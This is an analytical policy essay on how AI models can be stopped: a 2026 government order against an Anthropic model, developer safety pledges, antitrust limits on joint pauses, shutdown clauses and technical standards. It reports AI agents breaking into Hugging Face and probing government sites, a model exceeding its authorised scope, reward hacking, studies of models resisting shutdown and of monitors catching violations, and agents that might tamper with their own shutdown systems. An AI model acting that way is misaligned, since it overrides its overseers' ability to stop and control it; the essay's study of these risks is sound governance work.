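### The case for acting fast and in secret

Even critics of the order accept part of the argument for it. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model of this class could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial systems and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Hoefer adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government may reasonably refuse to wait for proof. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, while a public consultation takes months. The June letter got a result within an evening. OpenAI's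 staff, by contrast, saw warning signs for weeks that summer and kept testing.

There is also a reason to keep the evidence from the public, because attackers could use published details of a bypass. But it is not a reason to withhold the evidence from Anthropic, which needed it to repair the fault. The company says it received no specific details with the order. The House members offered to hear the evidence in a classified session, which would have allowed some scrutiny without publication.

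The order may have slowed the repair by barring foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Anthropic's foreign staff did not regain permission to use Mythos 5 until 26 June. It is not known whether this delayed the new classifier.

### Would a statute have prevented the trouble?

Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards and a procedure, whatever one thinks of the June evidence. In his view, the government can use this power on any frontier model, and no framework governs how it does so.

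But the June order already rested on a statute that sets out a procedure. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review took place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. His testimony left the question about public notice unanswered, but it shows that an agency can choose a faster procedure when the law provides several.

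A new shutdown law would therefore need to close the other routes to a shutdown, or at least apply its safeguards to them. Otherwise Commerce could keep using export controls whenever the new law's triggers were too narrow. The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers probably would have been too narrow in June. Drafting a bill also doesn't guarantee clear rules. In October, Klaassen and Frazier still found it "dangerously unclear" who would use the kill switches that lawmakers were proposing, and when.

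A good statute could have prevented several of the failures in June. It could have required the government to give the company written reasons, in confidence if necessary, and to name an official who would decide on restart. It could also have set a deadline for review, which under the AI Kill Switch Act's procedure would have been within about a week of the order. The government could still have ordered an emergency stop without holding a hearing first.

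The dispute over how dangerous the bypass was would have remained. CAISI can test models, but as Hoefer points out, no published standard links its findings to a restriction. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that rates how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low for added capability, but it might score high for ease of turning it into an attack, since a simple request was enough. Someone would still have to decide which score matters more, and it should not be the company under investigation.

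### The risk of political misuse

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the June order came. It had refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American firm. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found this was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

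This makes suspicion reasonable but does not prove that the order was punishment. The complaint reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from a shutdown. Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order and withdrew the controls within three weeks. The request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 also suggests a wider worry about hacking. But the government reportedly had no plans in June to impose similar controls on comparable models. R Street's concern holds whatever the motive, because any later administration can use the same kind of letter against any company it dislikes.

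Days before the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed giving the government the power to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The House members asked more specifically whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. Testing every model against one standard would be the hardest of these safeguards for a biased official to evade, because the official would have to explain sparing a rival with the same fault.

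Courts offer less protection than the ruling against the Pentagon suggests. HSF Kramer's lawyers think negotiation may serve a company better than litigation, and Anthropic did get its models back by negotiating. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue, even over an unlawful order, so a safeguard that relies on the company to complain may never be used. If orders expired after a fixed period unless officials renewed them with reasons that an independent reviewer could examine, that safeguard would apply even when the company was unwilling to fight.

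## How far do developers' own commitments go?

The argument for leaving shutdown rules to developers is that they control the models. A company that hosts its own model can cut off one account, one capability or the whole service within minutes, and its engineers are often the first to notice a problem. It can also change its rules quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, while the EU's stop-button requirement became law in 2024 and will not apply before December 2027.

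The same freedom lets a company delete a rule as quickly as it wrote it. In July, OpenAI had the controls and several warnings but continued testing. The value of a developer's commitment depends on exactly what it promises and whether the developer keeps it while a rival is catching up.

### What the texts promise

A company can promise not to build or release a dangerous model, or to withdraw one that people already use. Withdrawal is the harder promise, because by then customers depend on the model, and it matters most for a kill switch. Perez finds no promise to withdraw a model in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

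| Text | Promise not to develop or release | Promise to stop a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below set thresholds | None stated |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | To delay development and deployment "as needed", in two of three scenarios about competitors | None, according to Perez |
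| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Not to release a "High" model without sufficient safeguards; to halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards | Only to review safeguards that seem to be failing |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | To withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | None, according to Perez |

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company set its own risk thresholds and change its approach if it explains why in public. It does not say that the promise not to deploy a model includes a promise to withdraw one. A generous reading could include withdrawal for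 hosted models, since they are "deployed" every day they stay online, but this reading fails for open-weight models because a company such as Z.ai cannot withhold weights it has already published.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which open a new route. It is less clear about models already in service. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it promises to check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". The review might lead OpenAI to withdraw a model, but the company doesn't commit to doing so. It lists the ability to resist shutdown as a subject for research, along with other skills a model would need to survive on its own, and plans to start tracking that ability more formally.

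OpenAI comes closer in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework defines loss of control to include being unable to shut a model down. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which that decision might no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers, but OpenAI attaches no action to them. The framework also says that OpenAI's response teams will "mitigate and contain incidents", which could well include switching a model off, but the procedures are in an internal plan.

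Perez's finding is therefore right about OpenAI's published frameworks, but the company may still have an unpublished shutdown procedure. The finding also does not cover the EU's Code of Practice, in which signatory companies promise to withdraw a model if they no longer accept its risks.

According to Perez, Google DeepMind treats unacceptable risk as a question to settle before release. Yet it also considers the chance that someone will bypass or disable its safeguards, which could happen long afterwards. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, is older and more general but more practical. It tells developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach every copy in use. Perez points out that even this standard does not require anyone to build a way to stop a system. It does show that a company can write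 down such details without waiting for a legislature.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

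Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, made that commitment conditional on competitors. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, Anthropic would consider slowing down if it had a "significant lead", or if there was strong evidence that every company developing highly capable models had robust protections. It "will not necessarily delay" if rivals are going ahead with weaker protections.

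Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the danger to society depends on all developers together, so if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious and doesn't depend on greed, but any developer can believe that it is the careful one, which gives all of them the same reason to continue. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

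Whether Anthropic broke its word is disputed, and no one has the authority to decide what its pledge meant, as a court could with a contract. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who pushed for the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. It also admits that readers could easily have taken the old policy for a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

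In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause its work whenever it thinks appropriate, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Any company already has that freedom, and the clarification gives outsiders no assurance that Anthropic will use it.

OpenAI still promises, on paper, to halt at the Critical level, so Tech Newsday slightly overstates the matter when it concludes that no major laboratory now has a binding public commitment to halt if its safety measures fall behind. But OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Those conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its requirements quietly, although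 OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

### Two firms that would both rather stop

Suppose two firms, Maple and Oak, each run a model that has begun to behave dangerously. A firm that keeps its model running earns $3 billion. Each model left running also costs both firms $2 billion in expected losses, because an accident at either one would bring lawsuits and scare customers away from the whole industry. The table shows each firm's result in billions of dollars, with Maple's first.

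| | Oak stops | Oak keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **Maple stops** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **Maple keeps running** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Oak stops, Maple earns $1 billion by running and nothing by stopping. If Oak keeps running, Maple loses $1 billion by running and $2 billion by stopping. Maple is therefore $1 billion better off running whatever Oak does, and the same is true of Oak. In this prisoner's dilemma, both keep running and lose $1 billion each, although each would prefer that both stop.

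If a binding rule imposes a certain fine of more than $1 billion for running, each firm does better by stopping, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. Real penalties may fall short of these levels. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover reaches $1 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $33 billion, and the AI Kill Switch Act's top rate of $20 million a day would take 50 days to reach that amount. The rule also leaves both firms better off than before, which helps to explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. *Living Without an AI Kill Switch* (Woods, 2026) observed in April 2026 that technology leaders who had long opposed rules were now calling for them.

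A conditional promise can work without a fine. Suppose each firm promises to stop if the other does, can see whether the other has stopped, and will restart at once if it hasn't. Neither can then gain by running alone, so both stop, because stopping together has a payoff of 0 and running together has a payoff of −1.

The weak point of such promises is that cheating may go undetected. Suppose Oak promises to stop but secretly keeps running, and Maple catches it with probability *p* and restarts. Oak gets −1 if caught and +1 if not, so cheating is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, which is more than zero whenever *p* is below one half. In this example, promises hold only if cheats are more likely than not to be caught. A third firm that had promised nothing could also release the others from their promises, because Anthropic's wording refers to evidence about all the developers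 of highly capable models.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If a running model cost its own maker more than $3 billion, each firm would stop its model without any rule or promise. The table also covers only the two firms, so even the outcome they both prefer leaves out the effects on bystanders such as Hugging Face.

### Evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for coordinated "capability checkpoints" as models become more powerful, according to Perez. His proposal could make cheating easier to detect. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to admitting evaluators. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had called for the ability to slow AI development deliberately.

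An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have seen the alert of 27 June, weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing. Whether this would have helped depends on the evaluator's terms. An evaluator who may speak only to the host company doesn't help its rivals to trust it. The evaluator also couldn't have prevented the tests from resuming without the power to order a stop or to report the danger to somebody who could. Perez notes that the proposal concerns the pace of development and leaves open how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

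The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same gap. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It says each company should have internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and Perez finds nothing in it about halting an AI system. An auditor could choose to test a company's shutdown capability, but the accord does not call for that test or require the company to have a shutdown capability. It acknowledges that its steps might later become law.

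### Would competition law allow a joint pause?

In August Anthropic urged the industry to adopt "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Coordinated pacing could breach competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly mentions agreements that limit production or technical development, a description that fits a joint pause in training.

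Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors may not defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could argue that their case differs because a short pause in response to a specific danger does not interfere with prices or customers. Relying on that argument would be risky, since companies that break antitrust law can face criminal charges and triple damages.

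European law leaves more room for agreements between competitors. They can be exempt from the prohibition if they bring benefits that consumers share, restrict no more than necessary and do not eliminate competition. The European Commission once allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. A temporary halt to one dangerous kind of training might also qualify, but an open-ended pause by every leading developer would be less likely to meet the condition on eliminating competition.

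A company can still stop its own model, and two companies can still stop separately because each has seen the same danger. The difficulty begins when they tell each other what they will do, as the conditional promise between Maple and Oak requires. Published conditions such as Anthropic's are safer than a private deal, though an enforcer could still ask whether they amounted to an invitation to agree.

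A government can remove most of this uncertainty by ordering the pause itself or by passing an exemption for safety agreements. Self-regulation may therefore need a legislature's help when one firm's restraint is not enough.

### Shutdown clauses in contracts

Customers can make a developer's promise legally binding by writing it into a contract. Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some are already asking AI vendors for the ability to stop a system. Customers cannot control a vendor's servers, and large companies do not always know when a vendor has switched on AI features in software they already use.

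A shutdown clause binds a vendor more firmly than a public pledge, because the vendor ordinarily can't change it alone and the customer can sue if the vendor ignores it. It can also specify details that the frontier frameworks omit, such as who may demand a shutdown and how fast the vendor must act. Bhargava advises customers to decide for themselves when and how far they would use the clause, so they don't disable a system they depend on.

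But a contract protects the parties who sign it, not a bystander such as Hugging Face, and a clause that lets one bank disconnect an agent doesn't protect the agent's other users. Small customers may also have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers. When a system causes harm, Bhargava expects it will be hard to show whether the model, the customer's data or the customer's supervision caused it, so a lawsuit may be a slow way to enforce the clause.

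### Stopping without a statute

The best reply to critics of self-regulation is that developers stopped work several times in 2026 although no AI statute required it. In February Anthropic undid part of the training of its Mythos Preview model after discovering reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In April it froze some of its training environments. According to Perez, it disclosed neither delay until August. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same month as the first delay, which suggests that a firm may do more or less than its written policy requires.

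OpenAI stopped all training and use of its research model on 25 July, after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model then in development, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Perez notes that development continued even though the company's framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it had not confirmed that Astra had reached that level, or that the stricter controls were the safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it kept its promise.

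Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended some training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is expensive, so this decision is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety before revenue.

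The example of Maple and Oak would lead us to expect these stops, because the danger threatened the developer itself. OpenAI's agents had broken into its own research systems, and the company faced public anger and a new bill in Congress. The episodes are weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a danger that falls mainly on outsiders, or to one that only the company has noticed. They also mostly concerned training, testing and unreleased models. None of the published accounts describes a developer choosing to withdraw a profitable frontier model from paying customers.

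Earlier promises have a mixed record. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When companies made the Seoul commitments a month later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor.

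Woods makes a similar case for testing, which she thinks may be insufficient in a race unless somebody regulates it. She wants independent auditors to judge a model against basic standards before anyone can buy or use it, but she also wants boards, insurers, customers and safety-minded employees to put pressure on developers. That division makes sense for shutdown too. Companies have stopped quickly once they accepted that something was wrong, but they have been less reliable at recognising the danger, and they still decide for themselves when to start again. After its September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it does not need anyone outside the company to agree that they are adequate.

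## What can technical standards settle that a statute cannot?

A technical standard can settle how quickly a stop must take effect, what condition it must leave the machine in and how the stop should be tested. Legislators usually leave these details out of a statute because they change with the engineering. But a standard gives nobody the right to order a stop, and companies need not follow it unless a law or a contract obliges them to. This division of work has served factory machinery well, but the existing standards for AI agents supply little of the detail they are supposed to add to the laws.

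### How a standard is made and gains force

Committees of experts write standards, mostly under private bodies whose members are national institutes such as Germany's DIN. The main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had published over 100 AI-related standards of its own by 2024, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It is writing the standards for the AI Act.

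A European standard starts as a working group's draft. National members open it to public enquiry, vote on it and send in comments. The working group deals with the comments, a final vote normally follows, and the national institutes adopt the result.

Many companies choose to adopt a standard because it saves them from inventing their own method or because customers ask for it. Customers can also require the standard in a contract. When the customer is a government, this can make a voluntary standard compulsory for all its suppliers.

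The EU gives harmonised standards more weight. Recognised bodies develop them at the Commission's request to translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement. A company may choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

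A statute can also delegate the writing of the technical rule to a named body and make the result binding. Companies then have no choice of method. EU rules on automated trading work this way, and so did part of an 1893 American railway law.

### What AI standards contain on stopping

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify that it does so. The standard addresses stopping an AI system only in an annex of guidance. Clause B.6.2.7, as Perez describes it, mentions a rollback plan and turning features off as items to include in a documented plan for handling failures. Other clauses suggest telling users how and when to override the system. None of these clauses requires that anyone be able to stop the system, so a company could be certified without a working way to shut its system down.

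The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is firmer. Its MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms, "in place and applied", to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for someone to be responsible for them. It gives a rough trigger but no time limit, test or order of steps. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* reports that a House task force concluded in 2024 that the framework "is not a standards document". The bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu, would make federal agencies use the framework anyway.

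IEEE 7009, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2024, covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including ways to measure and test how well a system fails safely. Its methods should help most where engineers already know which state is safe. A drone can land and a robot arm can hold still, but an AI agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to new software has no obvious safe state.

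The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, could matter more than any of these, because companies may one day use it to show that they meet the AI Act's stop-button rule. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as requirements and guidance for any sector, intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It is still a draft, so following it does not yet create a presumption of compliance. The final version will also need to define "safe state", since the Act does not. Otherwise, a company that follows the standard will still have to prove by other means that its system reaches one.

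### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the US House on 9 September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards for controlling AI agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the congressman's office, says the standards would help an organisation find every agent on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and revoke an agent's access at any moment. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), NIST would have a year after enactment to produce the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

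The bill concerns organisations that use agents, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act concerns developers. If a retailer's purchasing agent ordered unwanted stock, as in the earlier example, the standards would help the retailer find the agent and withdraw its passwords. An inventory is a sensible place to start. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, referring to AI spread across phones, laptops and data centres.

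The standards would work less well against intruders. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face would not register themselves in their victim's inventory, although an agent without a valid identity could set off an alarm. The Stop Rogue AI Act could also overlap with the AI Kill Switch Act. NIST's standards would have to be compatible with CISA's shutdown standards under the AI Kill Switch Act for a customer's stop and a developer's stop to work together. Both bills lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then.

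Without waiting for the bill, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, run by its testing body, CAISI. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a consultation on agent security, which closed on 9 March, and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions, with comments due by 2 April. Both are directly relevant to shutdown, because an organisation can't withdraw an agent's permissions if it can't tell the agent apart from the employee whose account it uses. The initiative aims to produce voluntary, industry-led guidelines.

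CAISI has no statutory basis. The draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would establish it in law and give it $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

### Three ways to stop a machine

EU machinery law shows how a short legal duty and a detailed standard can fit together. The Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the button must only make a restart possible, so restarting the machine remains a separate decision. The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

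ISO 13850 turns this duty into design requirements. A single human action must trigger the stop, and the stop must override all the machine's other functions. The standard also specifies the red button on a yellow background. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column of the table applies them to an AI agent, but only by analogy.

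| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example | Possible equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | A conveyor belt that halts when its motor loses power | End the agent's program and revoke its credentials immediately |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then goes off | A heavy spinning drum that its motor has to brake | Let the agent complete or reverse its current transaction, then revoke its credentials |
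| 2 | It stays on after a controlled stop | A robot arm that holds a part in position between tasks | Pause the agent but leave its memory and access intact |

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the machine with the power to move. The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks. On a machine with a spinning drum, for example, cutting the power immediately can be less safe, because the drum coasts for longer than if its motor had braked it.

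The same choice arises with software. Suppose an agent is moving money between two accounts and has made the withdrawal but not the deposit. A category 0 stop leaves the money missing from both accounts until somebody repairs the records. A category 1 stop avoids this by letting the agent's program take one more step, which would be unwise if the agent were in the middle of an attack. A useful standard would specify which kind of stop suits which danger. A statute could hardly list all the cases, and Perez found no law in force that specifies the sequence of steps in a stop.

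### What 45 minutes cost Knight Capital

Automated trading is a closer precedent because the thing to stop is software. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began using new order-routing code, which a technician had failed to install on one of eight servers. On that server, the launch reactivated code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The old code kept sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

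The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that one of Knight's internal systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, and that nobody had acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because the old code then ran on those servers as well.

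The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Its 2014 law on financial markets sets only a general requirement for effective controls. The European Securities and Markets Authority drafted the details, and the Commission adopted them as Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Other articles require real-time alerts within five seconds of the event and require compliance staff to have either access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does.

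This is more exact than anything in the AI laws in force. It specifies what to cancel, where and how soon, and it helps the firm halt one faulty algorithm without halting the rest. But the kill function cancels only unfilled orders. Knight's losses came from completed trades, so a kill switch would have helped only by ending the trading sooner. The same limit applies to an AI agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations, which Perez describes as one of six ways a stop can fail.

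### Brakes by statute, couplings by committee

The US Safety Appliance Act of 1893 treated two pieces of equipment differently. For brakes, it required each train in interstate traffic to have enough cars with power brakes that the engineer "can control its speed" (quoted in Perez) without brakemen turning hand brakes on each car. Congress set the required result and left the railroads to choose the type of power brake.

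The act also required couplers that lock on impact, so that workers no longer had to stand between moving cars. Such couplers meet properly only if the drawbars that carry them are at about the same height. Congress left an industry body, the American Railway Association, to set that height and gave it 90 days to do so. If the association failed, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, had to set it. The association chose 34½ inches above the rails for standard-gauge freight cars, with up to three inches of variation between empty and loaded ones. From July 1895, it was illegal to use noncompliant cars in interstate traffic.

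A railroad later argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to others, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908). In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), however, the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors. A law that let an industry group specify how AI shutdowns work would be more likely to survive a court challenge if a federal agency had to approve the specifications.

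On British railways, the specification for passenger alarms has improved while the legal duty has stayed much the same. Since 1868 the law has required a way for passengers to alert the crew. Under the current European standard, the driver can keep a train moving after an alarm between stations, since passengers can get out more safely at a platform. But an alarm that works as designed can still fail passengers if they can't tell that it has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and climbed out onto the track. An AI standard should also require the system to acknowledge a stop command, or an operator may assume the command has failed and try something more dangerous.

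### Known engineering and an unsolved problem

In these precedents the engineering came first, an advantage that AI lacks. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869 and Eli Janney his automatic coupler in 1873, twenty years before Congress acted. Trading venues could already cancel an order when the EU required firms to be able to cancel all their orders. The committees chose among working methods and made everyone use compatible ones.

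There is not yet an agreed way to stop an AI agent safely when several firms run its parts. The theory isn't settled for a single agent either. Benavoli and colleagues, whom Perez cites, show why a designer cannot make an agent accept shutdown just by penalizing disobedience. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points. An agent with a task worth 1,001 points gains by disobeying, and raising the penalty only raises the value at which this happens. No finite penalty is enough, so the designer must instead rank the stop command above every other goal. Even this works only if the surrounding infrastructure "can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

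A committee that wrote a method into a standard now could easily choose a bad one. For example, Schlatter and colleagues tested putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over anything a user types. According to Perez, most models became more likely to resist shutdown than when the same instruction was in the user's message. The system prompt would seem a sensible place for the instruction, but if a harmonised standard had recommended it, companies would have gained a presumption of compliance by making their systems harder to stop.

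Even a mature shutdown system can be attacked. Process plants use separate safety controllers that bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit, and technical standards specify what the controllers must detect and how reliably they must respond. In 2017 investigators found malware designed to reprogram such controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent that is good at hacking could try to tamper with its own shutdown system in the same way, so a standard should require testing that system against an agent that is trying to get around it.

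Standards could still cover the parts that engineers do understand. A committee could already specify how a system verifies who is giving a stop command, how quickly a revoked password must stop working, and where to keep logs so that the agent cannot alter them. It might also specify advance warnings of violations. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Researchers would need to repeat that result on agents in real use before anyone based a rule on it.

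For the rest, the brake clause of 1893 is a better model than the coupling height. A standard could require a result, such as stopping all outside action within ten seconds of a valid command, and let companies compete to find methods that achieve it. The committee would then not have to guess which methods would work. The time limit would still need supporting evidence, and a fast stop is not always safe, as the example of the two accounts shows.

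### Objections to leaving it to committees

Critics object that industry dominates the committees. Taking part takes staff time over several years, which a large company can spare more easily than a trade union or a patients' group. Firms may also favour standards that suit their own products. Infoblox, which sells services based on the domain name system (the internet's address book), supports the Stop Rogue AI Act and praises it for promoting standards built on that system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, also backs the bill. Their preferred design may well be the best one, since it is open and already works across the internet, but both companies would profit from it.

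The usual reply is that anyone can comment. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, confirms that all stakeholders in a member country can comment during a public enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national standards body. Seventeen outside organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, also have partner or liaison status in JTC 21, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of dominance, because liaison organisations can only comment on the draft, while countries vote on it. A stronger safeguard is to let a public body step in, as the Interstate Commerce Commission could in 1893. The AI Act similarly lets the European Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver suitable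 standards.

Late standards were one reason the EU postponed the stop-button duty. The AI Act's quality management standard gives an idea of the pace. Its enquiry ended on 22 January 2026 and its formal approval stage closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), when it was still unpublished and not harmonised. At the same speed, the human oversight standard would complete formal approval by about the end of February 2027. Companies would then have nine months before the duty applies to stand-alone systems, less the time the Commission needs to assess and cite the standard. The risk management draft moved more slowly. JTC 21 finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), but the enquiry version is dated May 2026.

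The standards bodies have tried to speed up in a way that somewhat reduces public influence. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, to skip the final vote on AI standards if the enquiry result is positive. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. If a trade union finds a serious gap in the stop requirements, the standard could therefore still be published with that gap.

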